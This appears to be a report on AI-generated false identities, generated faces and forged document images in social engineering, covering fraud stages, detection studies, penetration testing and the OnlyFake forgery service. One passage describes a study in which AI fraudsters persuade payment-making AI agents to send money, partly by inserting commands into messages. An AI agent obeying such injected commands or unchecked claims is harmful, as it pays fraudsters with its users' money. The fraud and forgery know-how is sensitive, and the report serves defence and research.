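# AI-generated false identities and documents in social engineering: how they work, their use in security testing and their misuse

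## Social engineering, false identities and security tests

Social engineering is deceiving people into giving up access, money or information. It usually requires a false identity, because the target would refuse if they knew who was really asking. Fraudsters used to build that identity by hand, from stolen photographs and text they wrote themselves. Generative AI models, which learn from large numbers of examples to produce new text, pictures, sound or video, can now make most of its parts, including a face, a career history, a driving licence, weeks of friendly messages and a voice on the phone. Some organisations hire security testers to try to deceive their staff, and those testers can use some of the same material with permission.

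### Definitions

Official definitions of social engineering have widened. The *social engineering* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several. One covers only tricking someone into revealing information, such as a password. Another, which NIST uses in its current guidelines on digital identity, also covers unauthorised access and fraud, and includes the method of associating with the target "to gain confidence and trust". MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of attackers' methods, emphasises what the target does. The actions listed in MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026) include password resets, changes to login security and approvals of payments.

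The wider wording is more useful because much of the damage doesn't involve revealing a secret. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that maps security vocabularies onto one another, notes that a clerk who changes a bank account number in the company's records hasn't really disclosed any data.

A pretext is the false story that explains who the deceiver is and why they are asking. Good pretexts contain a lot of truth. *Detection and Amelioration of Social Engineering Vulnerability in Contingency Table Data* (2023) explains that people accept a story once they recognise enough of its parts as true, so the deceiver picks false parts that fit with the true ones. The more certain the target wants to be, the more parts they need to recognise. Anything that lowers that standard, such as a deadline, lets a story pass with less truth in it.

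The target of social engineering may now be a personal AI agent, a program that acts for a user through the user's accounts and can make payments. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fraudster could persuade such agents to make payments. Its simulation covers 320 tasks, in Chinese and English, in which an AI plays the fraudster and can only send messages. On the Chinese tasks, the attacks' success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against a small open model. No model checked even a third of the claims it could have checked. The success rate also depends on the agent's instructions and the fraudster's methods. A safety instruction cut the rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, but with the same instruction in place, the rate was 45% when the fraudster also inserted commands to the agent into the messages.

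### The stages of an operation

Mouton and colleagues' 2014 model of a social engineering operation, as presented in *Security in IS and social engineering* (2024), has six phases, beginning with the choice of a goal. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) divides an operation into eight. Both follow much the same order, which can be summarized as research, choosing an identity, first contact, building trust and making the request.

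Research means finding out who works where, who deals with whom and how they write to each other. A false identity can already help here, since people show a contact things they would hide from a stranger. MITRE's *Establish Accounts* (2020) records that Star Blizzard, a hacking group linked to Russia's FSB security service, set up fraudulent profiles on professional networking sites for this purpose.

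Deceivers choose an identity that suits their goal. Someone who wants a password reset poses as an employee who can't log in. Someone who wants an engineer to open a file might pose as a recruiter. The North Korean Lazarus Group did this in a campaign that MITRE lists under impersonation. Its members approached people on LinkedIn and held job interviews with them to get them to download malicious software.

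A false identity gives the attacker a plausible reason to make first contact. Recruiters and suppliers often write to strangers, so a message from one is unlikely to seem odd. The identity also has to withstand a quick search. The target may look the sender up at any point, as MITRE's *Establish Accounts* entry warns, so attackers give the invented person a public history and plausible connections.

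Building trust can take minutes or months. *Social engineering* (2021) gives an example of the slow approach, in which someone uses a fake profile to share pictures, messages and stories until the target is at ease. The false identity must stay consistent from one conversation to the next, including details such as the person's job and family.

The request comes last, when it should look like the sender's ordinary business. It may start small. One attack script that He and colleagues wrote for their tests, drawing on real fraud cases, opens with a request for $50 for parking and works up to a $3,000 deposit for surgery. Ashraf thinks this stage depends on "decision compression", in which the deceiver leaves the target less time and fewer channels to check the request. A boss's authority makes checking feel rude, and a demand for secrecy rules out asking a colleague. This is plausible, but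 it is one practitioner's model. Ashraf has applied it only to a single incident as a pilot, and offers his four hypotheses for others to test.

*Digital Deception* (2023) and *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) both go through the stages of a social engineering attack and find uses for AI at every one. *Digital Deception* follows Mouton's phases, while *Beyond Data Privacy* divides the attack into four stages. Experiments are needed to determine how much AI helps at each stage.

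### Persona, impersonation and synthetic identity

Reports on AI and fraud often run together three things that fail in different ways.

A persona is an invented person with a name, a face, a history and accounts. The group that MITRE calls CURIUM ran a network of personas on Facebook and LinkedIn, often posing as an attractive woman, to form relationships with its victims. Because the person is invented, there is nobody to report the impersonation. But there are also no classmates to confirm the persona's history, and checking with a former employer tends to expose it.

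Impersonation means posing as a particular real person or organisation, and it relies on the trust people already have in them. Members of the LAPSUS$ group phoned a company's help desk posing as real employees, using personal details they had collected beforehand. An attacker can also break into the real person's account and write from there. MITRE's *Social Media Accounts* entry notes that people who know the account's owner may then trust the attacker. The weakness of impersonation is that the target can phone the real person to check.

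Synthetic identities are a tool of credit fraud. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* describes combining personal data to fabricate a person or entity for dishonest gain. Typically, the fraudster pairs a real US Social Security number with an invented name and date of birth. The deception is aimed mainly at a lender's record system. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, the first application for credit usually fails because the "person" has no history, but the lender's enquiry opens a credit file. The fraudster then pays on time for months or years, gets a higher credit limit, borrows all the available credit and disappears. The Social Security number often belongs to a child, an elderly person, a prisoner or a homeless person, who may not check a credit report for years.

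Part of the confusion comes from the word "synthetic", which people also use for anything an AI has generated. The Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?* describes criminals who use generative AI to produce the supporting documents and selfies for these credit identities. But a fraudster can build a synthetic identity without AI, and a statistic about credit files is poor evidence about fake recruiters on LinkedIn.

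### Penetration tests and red teams

A penetration test is an attack on an organisation's defences, carried out with its consent and within set limits. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) divides it into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Managers approve the test during planning, before any testing begins. The testers then often use the same tools as real attackers on live systems.

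Social engineering tests use deception because real attackers do. In NIST's examples, one tester poses as the help desk and asks an employee for a password, and another calls the help desk posing as an employee and asks for a password reset. Secure software won't stop such an attacker if the person at the help desk skips the identity check, and testing the software alone won't reveal that problem. NIST's guide says testers should report which tactics worked and which failed, and use the results to improve security without singling out individuals.

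A red team imitates a particular kind of adversary more fully. NIST's *red team* entry defines it as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack against an organisation. According to NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the blue team typically defends the organisation over a significant period and in realistic working conditions. If the adversary would spend two months building a relationship with someone on LinkedIn, the red team may need a persona that can do the same.

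### What the models take in and give out

A language model is given an instruction and any material the user adds, such as somebody's public posts or an earlier exchange of emails. It then writes a continuation piece by piece, each time choosing something likely to come next. It can produce a CV, copy a writing style or answer a message that has just arrived. Fluent text can still be false, but this doesn't matter for a CV that is meant to be invented. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) reports that criminals use such text to fill social media profiles in bulk and to remove the language mistakes that used to put readers on guard. With access to a browser and a mailbox, the model becomes an agent that can also send the messages.

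An image generator creates a new picture from a written description and often a sample picture. Many start from random noise and refine it in steps until it fits the description. The resulting face need not belong to anyone. The FBI lists fraudulent uses of such images, including profile photographs, forged identity documents and snapshots that convince victims they are dealing with a real person. A generated passport is still only an image, with no chip and no entry in the issuing office's register.

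A voice cloner uses a recording of someone speaking to read written text aloud in that person's voice. Some versions instead convert a live speaker's voice during a call. A few seconds of public audio, such as a podcast or a company's earnings call, can be enough, according to MITRE's *Deepfake-Assisted Phishing* entry.

A face-swapping model combines pictures of one person's face with video of another person, producing video in which the first person's face follows the second person's movements. It can run during a video call. *Criminals Increasing Use of Generative AI to Commit Fraud*, by the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, warns that a smartphone app or free software is enough to do this. The swap doesn't change the performer's voice, so deceiving a target who knows the real voice also requires a voice cloner. Recorded video needs no live performer. In July 2026 the FBI described AI-generated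 clips of one of its senior leaders that sent fraud victims to a copy of the bureau's complaints website. The bureau said such material is now often difficult to identify.

### A false supplier

Suppose that a fictional company, Tolworth Pumps, pays about £40,000 a month for parts from a fictional supplier, Keswick Castings. A fraudster sees on Keswick's website that Tolworth is a customer, and learns from a networking site that Denise Marlow handles Tolworth's supplier payments. The fraudster emails Denise as "Joan Pell", introducing herself as a new member of Keswick's accounts team, from an address that differs from Keswick's by one letter. Joan asks for nothing in this email, and the following week she helps Denise with a query about a delivery. Then, four days before the monthly payments go out, she writes that Keswick has changed banks and attaches a letter from the new one. Denise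 rings the number in Joan's email signature to check, and Joan answers. Denise sends the payment to the new account, and three weeks later the real Keswick asks why its invoice is overdue.

Joan is a persona inside an impersonated company, and the account that receives the money could well be in the name of a synthetic identity. Real cases often combine all three.

| Part of the fraud | Can AI supply it? |
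|---|---|
| Research on both firms | Largely. A language model can collect and sort public pages, but payment dates and amounts rarely appear there |
| Joan's emails | Yes |
| Joan's photograph and career | Yes |
| The bank's letter | Yes, as an image or file |
| Joan's voice on the phone | Yes, though any accomplice would do, since Denise has never heard her |
| The look-alike address | A person or an AI agent has to register it |
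| The receiving account | In part. Forged images may help, but a bank still has to accept the customer |

A cloned voice would matter more if the fraudster had posed as Alan Rudd, Keswick's credit controller, whom Denise has known for ten years.

None of this strictly needs AI. The FBI was already warning of the "Supplier Swindle" in its 2016 notice *Business E-mail Compromise*. In the Federal Reserve's *Scam Scenario* for training staff, an extra letter in the email address is enough to deceive the victim. In 2025, victims reported to the FBI that they had lost $3 billion to frauds that used a false or stolen business email account. Only about $30 million of that came from complaints that mention AI, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*. That 1% is almost certainly too low, because victims only mention AI if they notice it, and Denise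 would have had no reason to notice.

The standard defence is also older than the models. Cathay Bank's *Vendor Payment Fraud* page tells customers to confirm any change by ringing the contact and number already in their files, never the number that came with the request. Ashraf predicts that fraudsters will respond by intercepting such calls, and the hardest of He and colleagues' tests include accomplices who intercept them. The old advice would have been enough against Joan, because the number in Tolworth's files would have put Denise through to Alan Rudd, who has no colleague of that name.

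## Inventing a person: faces, histories and profiles

Joan Pell, the invented accounts clerk who defrauded Tolworth Pumps, needed only an email signature and a helpful manner, because Denise never looked her up. A persona that has to survive a search or months of conversation also needs a face, usually shown in several pictures, along with a consistent life history and other accounts whose owners seem to know the person. AI can now supply most of this, but it can't put the person into records that other people keep, and the lack of such records exposed one of the first known personas with a generated face.

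### The Katie Jones profile

In early 2019, someone using the name Katie Jones invited foreign policy experts to connect on LinkedIn. The profile showed a red-haired woman in her thirties with a fellowship at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and degrees in Russian studies from the University of Michigan. *Spy used AI-generated face to connect with targets* (Satter, 2019), an Associated Press report, revealed that Jones did not exist. Several specialists told Satter that the photograph was apparently computer-generated. One pointed to inconsistencies around the eyes, a glow around the hair and smudges on one cheek. Nobody established who ran the account, though experts who looked at its activity thought it typical of espionage.

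Keir Giles, a Russia specialist at the London think tank Chatham House, became suspicious of her for reasons other than her face. He was already wary because a separate operation had recently targeted him, and he thought he ought to have heard of anyone who had worked in his field for years. CSIS then told the Associated Press that it employed nobody by that name, and the university could find no record of her degrees.

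Generated faces have since kept appearing on false profiles. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) mentions accounts that used such faces to harass people on social media. *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors* (Hoffman, 2026) describes a similar problem at expert networks, firms that connect clients with paid specialists. Some of these firms now check identity documents and ask questions designed to trip up an AI avatar.

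Many false profiles still use no generated face. TechSpot's *This guy has spent two years hunting fake job listings on LinkedIn* (2026) describes scammers who create batches of recruiter profiles with copied photographs. An image search may find the original of a copied photograph and its real owner, but a generated photograph has no original to find.

### How a program makes a face

The specialists suspected that a generative adversarial network, or GAN, had made Katie Jones's picture. A GAN trains two models in competition, one that generates images of faces and one that classifies images as real or generated. Over many rounds, the first learns to produce increasingly realistic images. StyleGAN2 and its successor StyleGAN3, two widely used GANs, produced the faces in several of the best-known experiments on this subject.

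Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* that a GAN only makes faces in the style of its training pictures, and that the user typically can't specify sex, ethnicity or background. A chatbot with an image generator lets the user specify all three, so the maker of a persona can write the career first and then request a face to suit it.

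### Whether people can tell

In a 2022 study, the psychologist Sophie Nightingale and the computer scientist Hany Farid showed 315 people 128 faces each, from a set of 800 that mixed real photographs with StyleGAN2 images. Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces* puts their accuracy at 48%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Another 219 people, who received training and feedback, reached 59%. A third group rated the synthetic faces 7.7% more trustworthy on average than the real ones. Nightingale and Farid suggest this is because synthetic faces resemble the average face, which people tend to trust.

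Accuracy in later studies ranges from worse than guessing to quite good. Gray and colleagues and Kramer and colleagues are at the low end. James Dunn, a psychologist at UNSW Sydney, and his colleagues found that ordinary viewers performed at chance, according to Dolan's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (2026). *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports 54% accuracy on portraits. Accuracy was about 65% in both *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) and *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026). Kim and Kim, who tested far more people than most of the others, found 85% accuracy in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026).

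| Study | Source of the false faces | Viewers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2 | 315 untrained, 219 trained | 48% untrained, 59% trained |
| Dunn and colleagues | StyleGAN2 | 89 motivated volunteers, 36 super-recognisers | 50.7% and 57.3% |
| Gray and colleagues, test with a real and a false face side by side | StyleGAN3 | 119 ordinary viewers and 69 super-recognisers untrained; 69 and 75 trained | 42% and 54% untrained; 48% and 64% trained |
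| Kramer and colleagues | ChatGPT with DALL·E | 110 | 43% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly | 172, aged 18–30 | 65.5% |
| Sulimani and colleagues | A website that sells generated portraits | 54 | About 65% |
| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 1,664, aged 20–69 | 85.2% |

Surprisingly, the older generators often fooled people more successfully. The choice of real photographs may partly explain this. Five of the seven studies took theirs from Flickr-Faces-HQ, the collection used to train StyleGAN3, so StyleGAN3's false faces share the photographic style of the real ones beside them. General-purpose generators have a distinct style. Kim and Kim did not remove it, and the phone users who reported judging by texture or a painting-like appearance tended to score higher.

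Kramer and colleagues adjusted the colour, brightness, contrast and blur of each ChatGPT image to match a particular real photograph. Their viewers then recognised only about 20% of the generated faces as generated, against about 80% of the ChatGPT faces in Kim and Kim's phone group. The two experiments also used different ChatGPT image generators, and Kim and Kim gave four practice trials with answers and recruited through social media, which probably attracted people who enjoy this kind of puzzle. How much each difference contributed is unknown, but the finish of the picture seems to matter at least as much as the anatomy of the face.

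A score well below 50% also needs explaining, because guessing wouldn't produce it. Kramer and colleagues' viewers called about 20% of the generated faces computer-generated, but they said the same of about 38% of the real ones. They suspected real people nearly twice as often. Researchers measure this with a quantity called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of generated faces that viewers call generated, F is the share of real faces that they call generated, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A viewer who guesses has an expected d′ of zero, however suspicious or trusting they are. With H at 0.20 and F at 0.38, d′ = z(H) − z(F) is about −0.84 + 0.31, or −0.53, which is close to the −0.50 that Kramer and colleagues report.

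Gray and colleagues gave people about five minutes of training in spotting false faces. They pointed out errors such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, then set ten practice faces with answers. When volunteers saw one face at a time, an untrained group caught 31% of the false ones and a trained group caught 51%. But the trained group was also readier to call any face false, and its sensitivity (d′) was −0.07, no different from guessing, compared with −0.49 for the untrained group. Super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, started from a higher level, and the training helped them by a similar amount. They caught 41% of the false faces without training (d′ of 0.02) and 64% with it (d′ of 0.74).

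Dunn's team thinks super-recognisers notice how average AI faces look. Psychologists describe faces as points in a "face space", with the average face at the centre and distinctive faces further out. In *Too good to be true*, the team found that AI faces lie closer to the centre than real ones, and that super-recognisers, unlike ordinary viewers, were more likely to judge the central faces artificial. Pooling the answers of eight super-recognisers improved their accuracy, but pooling ordinary viewers' answers didn't help.

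In *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, the university's account of this work, Gilbert (2026) quotes a co-author's warning that people who have played with ChatGPT haven't seen how realistic the most advanced systems are. But Gray and colleagues say the faces in Dunn's experiment came from StyleGAN2, the generator Nightingale and Farid also used. Averageness may not be a lasting clue either, since Ivory and colleagues' viewers rated Firefly's faces as slightly more distinctive than the real ones.

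Individual accuracy also varies widely around these averages. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), 34% of participants got at least nine of their first ten images right, compared with about 1% expected from guessing. In Kim and Kim's phone group, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points for each year of age, or about 24 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old.

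### Why the tests flatter the viewer

People in these experiments know that some of the faces are false, but someone glancing at a recruiter's profile has not been warned and is unlikely to study the picture. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* found that viewers needed more than ten seconds on average to do meaningfully better than chance.

The deceiver also chooses which picture to use, and a persona needs only one convincing face. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), viewers rated how artificial 320 synthetic faces looked, and only 82 reliably looked artificial. The other 238 weren't all convincing, since on average 41% of viewers still gave them a high score for artificiality.

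Judging profiles by their faces would also produce many false alarms, because experiments typically use equal numbers of real and false faces, whereas most profile photographs are presumably real. Ivory and colleagues' participants correctly labelled about 57% of the synthetic faces and wrongly suspected about 26% of the real ones. If 10 profiles in 1,000 were false, viewers this accurate would flag about 6 of them, along with about 260 real people. Even at Kim and Kim's 85%, if that rate held for both kinds of face, they would flag 8 or 9 false profiles and nearly 150 real people. An odd-looking face might therefore justify checking a profile further, but it would be weak grounds for accusing anyone.

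A generated face may make a false persona more attractive and memorable. Participants in Sulimani and colleagues' study rated the AI faces 4.6 out of 7 for attractiveness, compared with 3.6 for real faces, and later recognised 73% of the AI faces and 67% of the real ones. They saw only greyscale, cropped faces without hair, so these results may not apply to ordinary profile pictures.

### The same face in several pictures

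Every portrait of an invented person after the first has to look like the same person. Kramer and colleagues discuss this problem for celebrities and note that viewers are sensitive to small alterations in a face they know.

An invented person is easier to portray than a real one in one respect, because nobody has met them. The target has seen the face only in pictures the deceiver supplied, and people aren't very good at judging whether two photographs show the same stranger. After months of pictures, though, the target knows the face and is more likely to notice a wrong jawline.

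Image generators that accept a reference picture have made this kind of consistency much easier to achieve. Kramer and colleagues then generated new pictures of famous people and concluded that viewers couldn't distinguish them from real photographs. Celebrities may be an easier case, however, because the researchers suggest that the generator had learned their faces from the many photographs online. For an invented person, the only pictures available are those the deceiver has already made.

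Other details in a picture can expose a false persona even when the face is convincing. If a photograph shows the persona speaking at a conference, there should be a programme with their name in it, an audience, and probably other people's photographs of the same stage.

### A history that agrees with other people's records

Martin Oakes, a fictional persona, is a 34-year-old structural engineer who says he graduated from Leeds in 2014 and then spent ten years at a firm in Bristol. His story can go wrong if, for example, he tells a target about his sister in March and says in June that he is an only child. A person running a dozen identities could easily make that mistake. A language model with a list of Martin's facts can check every new message against it, which makes such contradictions much less likely, though models make mistakes too.

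Or the Bristol firm may have opened in 2019. A model with access to a search engine has a fair chance of finding this public fact before the target does.

However well the model writes, Martin will not appear in the university's register of graduates, the firm's payroll or the membership list of the engineers' professional body. The deceiver could forge a degree certificate, but it would only convince people who don't check with the university.

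Katie Jones's supposed post at CSIS gave people a good reason to accept her invitation, but a single enquiry could disprove it. A vaguer career would have been harder to check, though less impressive.

A missing record doesn't prove deception. People change their names or work for themselves, firms close, and some employers won't confirm anything about former staff. A missing record is strongest as evidence when the institution a person claims to belong to would certainly have a record of them, as CSIS would of its own fellows.

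### Connections and the age of an account

Katie Jones had only 52 connections, but they included a deputy assistant secretary of state and a senior aide to a senator. Satter spoke to about 40 people who had accepted her invitations, and many of them said they routinely accept invitations from strangers. The economist Paul Winfree, then under consideration for a seat on the Federal Reserve's board, told him, "I literally accept every friend request that I get." Jonas Parello-Plesner, whom spies had once targeted through LinkedIn, said other users can read each connection as a kind of endorsement. The people who accepted her invitations were therefore vouching for her unintentionally, and this part of the deception didn't require AI.

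A deceiver can also invent the supporters. Their accounts tend to open at about the same time, share similar details and connect mostly with one another. TechSpot describes batches of recruiter profiles with copied photographs and similar account details. AI can hide the resemblance by giving every account its own face, career and way of writing, but it doesn't change when the accounts opened or the order in which they connected. The platform holds those records, and an ordinary user usually sees only part of them.

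A young account is a weakness for the same reason. An AI agent could post as Martin every week for a year at little cost, but the scammer would still have to wait a year. Some scammers avoid the wait by taking over dormant accounts, as TechSpot also reports, which have a real opening date and often real contacts. An old account is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially if the name, face or profession on it has suddenly changed.

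In September 2026 LinkedIn announced new tools against false profiles and work histories (Sunil, 2026, *LinkedIn rolls out new tools to combat fake profiles and work histories*). Members can now confirm that a colleague or classmate has the experience they list. Anyone who vouches must have a verified profile and two-factor login, and must have been connected to the other person for at least a year (Сизов, 2026, *LinkedIn додає нові інструменти для боротьби з фальшивими профілями*). A batch of new personas can't meet that last condition straight away, however different their faces are. A real colleague with a verified account could still lie for a friend. LinkedIn says its members have verified 115 million profiles, which leaves out many genuine people, so the lack of a badge is no reason to suspect someone.

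## Forged document images

A convincing picture of a document is much easier to forge than the document itself, and sometimes people have to judge a document without holding it. Someone who asks Martin Oakes, the invented structural engineer, for proof of his degree might receive only a picture of a certificate. A bank is in a similar position when a new customer sends a photograph of a passport, and so was Denise when the letter about Keswick's new account arrived.

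### What a photograph leaves out

Much of the protection in a passport or identity card comes from its materials. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, explains that issuers use secure paper or polycarbonate, a hard plastic, and may combine several printing techniques on one card, including offset, inkjet and laser engraving. Each technique leaves its own texture. Iridescent ink has a glittery grain, and a hologram changes as the card tilts. Some documents also contain a chip that a chip reader can authenticate cryptographically. Anyone who forges a physical document has to imitate these features.

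A forger has far less to imitate in a picture of an identity document than in a physical one. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, compares what an examiner can learn from the card itself, a scan, a phone photograph and a video.

| Feature of a genuine document | What remains in a single phone photograph |
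|---|---|
| Layout, portrait, names, dates and numbers | Nearly everything |
| Fine background patterns and very small print | Some of it, if the picture is sharp |
| Holograms and iridescent ink | One fixed view, without the change as the card moves |
| Feel of the material, and inks that show under ultraviolet light | Nothing |
| Chip | Nothing |

The layout and text can still reveal a forgery. Das and colleagues point out that genuine documents of the same type and period look very alike, so a wrong font or a shifted line stands out to someone who knows the type. The fields also have to be consistent with one another. In a passport, for example, the printed date of birth must match the one in the machine-readable lines at the bottom.

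Blur, compression and poor light remove more evidence. Vinogradov warns that below a certain image quality, an examiner can't reliably tell whether any document is genuine or forged. This is a good reason to ask for a clearer photograph when the first is poor, though many honest people also send poor photographs.

Digitally signed QR codes, such as the one used in India's Aadhaar identity system, still offer protection in a picture. The Aadhaar code holds a signed copy of the printed personal details, so a checker can detect a changed name or date of birth by comparing the two, without consulting a database. However, the code can't show that the person who sent the picture is the cardholder.

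### Templates, edits and generated images

A forger can produce a forged document image by filling in a template, editing a genuine document or generating the whole image. A template is a blank version of a document that the forger reuses with a different name, number and portrait each time. An edit changes only one part of a genuine document, such as the date of birth. In a fully generated image, a model creates everything, including the background pattern and the text.

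These methods leave different evidence. Pictures made from one template share details that unrelated documents shouldn't, perhaps even the same table under the card. A company that receives thousands of applications might notice this, but somebody who receives a single picture can't. An edited document is genuine except in one place, so an examiner looks for a break in the texture or a field that contradicts another. A generated image has no genuine original, so its mistakes can be anywhere.

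In their survey, Das and colleagues rank forgeries by the skill they require. Printed copies and crude changes to text require the least, followed by moving parts from one document to another of the same type. Local changes with specialised AI tools require more. They rate generating a whole document as easier than making these local changes, because the user can describe the desired result in ordinary language.

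AI can contribute to all of these methods. A forger may put a generated face on a template or use a model to change a single date in a matching font. "AI-generated ID" can therefore mean a wholly synthetic image or a conventional template with an AI-generated portrait.

### OnlyFake

OnlyFake, the best-known seller of forged document images, operated from about 2021 to 2024. Its Ukrainian creator, Yurii Nazarenko, described its history in an interview for *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026), published that November by the technology news site 404 Media. Joseph Cox was also the journalist who first revealed OnlyFake's existence.

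Nazarenko began by editing scans by hand, pixel by pixel, in his grandfather's flat. He sometimes worked for more than 12 hours at a stretch, and one high-quality forgery could take a week. Templates made this faster, but he still had to fill them in himself until he built a website that inserted each customer's details automatically. He added generative AI later, when it became widely available. Antipov (2026), in *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН*, a Russian summary of the interview, specifies that the AI produced faces and backgrounds. The templates came from scans of real identity documents, which Nazarenko had paid for.

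According to the prosecutors' announcement, *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026), the site's customers could order driving licences for all fifty US states, American passports and Social Security cards, and passports of about 56 other countries. They could also choose whether the image looked like a scan or a photograph of a document lying on a table. They paid in cryptocurrency, about $15 for a single image according to Cox, with discounts for packages of up to 1,000.

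The site produced at least about 10,000 images, and Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million as its proceeds. At $15 each, 10,000 images would have brought in only $150,000. Reaching $1.2 million would have taken 80,000 images, or more with the discounts. Prosecutors put customers' payments at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The cryptocurrency may have gained value after customers paid, which would explain part of the gap, but the site probably produced well over 10,000 images.

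In 2024 Cox used an OnlyFake document for an invented person to get past the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and open an account. Banks and exchanges must establish who their customers are, a requirement known as "know your customer" or KYC. According to Antipov, former OKX employees said the exchange tightened its checks after the experiment. Cox's one attempt doesn't establish how often such forgeries worked.

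The FBI began making test purchases in May 2024, and its agents obtained false passports, driving licences and a Social Security card. Nazarenko, whose customers reportedly included North Korean IT workers, had been withdrawing his earnings through an exchange account in his own name. Romania extradited him to the United States in September 2025, and in February 2026 he pleaded guilty to a fraud conspiracy charge that carried up to 15 years in prison. Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reports that in June the judge decided the year he had already spent in custody was enough. After his deportation in August he returned to Ukraine, and he later moved to Thailand. He told Cox that the project had grown faster than his understanding of its consequences, and admitted that he used to justify the sales by holding the buyers responsible for what they did with the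 images.

OnlyFake advertised its use of "neural networks", but after looking at published samples, Vinogradov proposed that the site relied mainly on templates and ordinary image editing, with AI perhaps helping with portraits, signatures and backgrounds. Files from a similar service contained traces of standard editing software.

Vinogradov published this in January 2026, ten months before the interview, and Nazarenko's account largely confirms it. The automatic filling, which let the site sell in bulk, came before the AI. We have only Nazarenko's recollection for this, but it fits the samples. Das and colleagues therefore overstate the role of AI when they describe the output as more than 10,000 AI-generated documents. The prosecutors didn't mention AI in their announcement.

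Even if every image generator had refused to draw identity documents, OnlyFake could still have filled in its templates. It would have needed another supply of faces and backgrounds, and its pictures might have looked more alike.

### Whether a model can forge the whole document

Vinogradov also directly tested several open image models and commercial ones such as Google's Nano Banana. The experiments included generating whole documents from a description, placing a blank card in a realistic scene, creating new portraits and adding text. Vinogradov then examined the results as a document expert would.

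The models generated whole documents poorly. Many had unreadable text, and the cards looked too clean and flat to have been used. Some results were too literal, with bears on Californian driving licences and Union Jacks on British documents.

The models did better when they started from an existing card, but they damaged it. When ten of them placed a blank card on a table or in a hand, they smoothed its security patterns, deformed small letters and sometimes got the card's size wrong. New portraits that should have looked laser-engraved resembled grey digital photographs with artificial grain. The models also altered areas they should have left unchanged, such as a security pattern running from the background into the portrait. Text they added often had the wrong font or size, and they sometimes turned the genuine text beside it into nonsense.

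Vinogradov concludes that the models reproduce the look of a document but not its forensic authenticity, and that people may be overestimating the risk of forgeries that could pass a forensic examination. The study was qualitative and used selected examples. Vinogradov didn't submit any pictures to a verification service or count how many people they deceived, so the study provides no pass rate.

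The conclusion is reassuring for an organisation that demands sharp pictures and examines their texture, but much less so for someone who glances at a photograph of a passport sent in a chat. Vinogradov notes that most people have never learned what a genuine document looks like up close, and suspects that some verification services also rely mainly on general appearance.

The risk of forgery also depends on the type of document. Das and colleagues mention a 2025 public demonstration in Bengaluru in which an AI model produced highly realistic copies of Indian Aadhaar and tax cards. They are particularly concerned about cards printed on plain PVC plastic without holograms or special inks, because a forger has little to reproduce beyond the surface design.

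### Errors in Chinese and Bengali text

Wrong characters in a forged document are easier to notice than wrong textures. Das and colleagues asked models 200 times to replace text on identity cards. The models produced correct characters in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields. One model, asked for the name 诸葛清雅, drew 诺昔请姨, getting all four characters wrong. A Chinese reader would spot this at once, but a clerk who can't read Chinese might not.

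The difference grows when a card has several fields. If each field succeeds or fails independently, the chance that a model gets all five fields of a card right in one attempt is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90 in English, and 0.12⁵ ≈ 0.000025 in Chinese,

or about one card in 40,000. Errors on the same card probably aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. Das and colleagues don't name the models beside these results, which matters because models differ enormously in this ability.

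Newer models have largely overcome the problem in Chinese. *UltraText Bench* (2026) gave 24 image-model configurations 432 written requests for pictures containing a lot of text, half in English and half in Chinese. Another AI model scored the results from 0 to 100, mainly for correct, complete and legible text. Three generations of OpenAI's image model scored as follows:

| Model | English, easiest level | Chinese, easiest level | English, hardest level | Chinese, hardest level |
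|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 75.8 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 97.3 | 39.2 | 77.2 | 18.2 |
| GPT Image 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.6 |

OpenAI released GPT Image 1.5 in December 2025, so its models' weakness in Chinese nearly disappeared in less than a year. The hardest English requests averaged almost 2,400 characters, far more than an identity card holds. However, a score of 99 doesn't mean 99% of the characters were correct, and some images with full marks had visible errors. The images showed items such as shop signs, menus and invoices, which lack the strict typography of an identity card.

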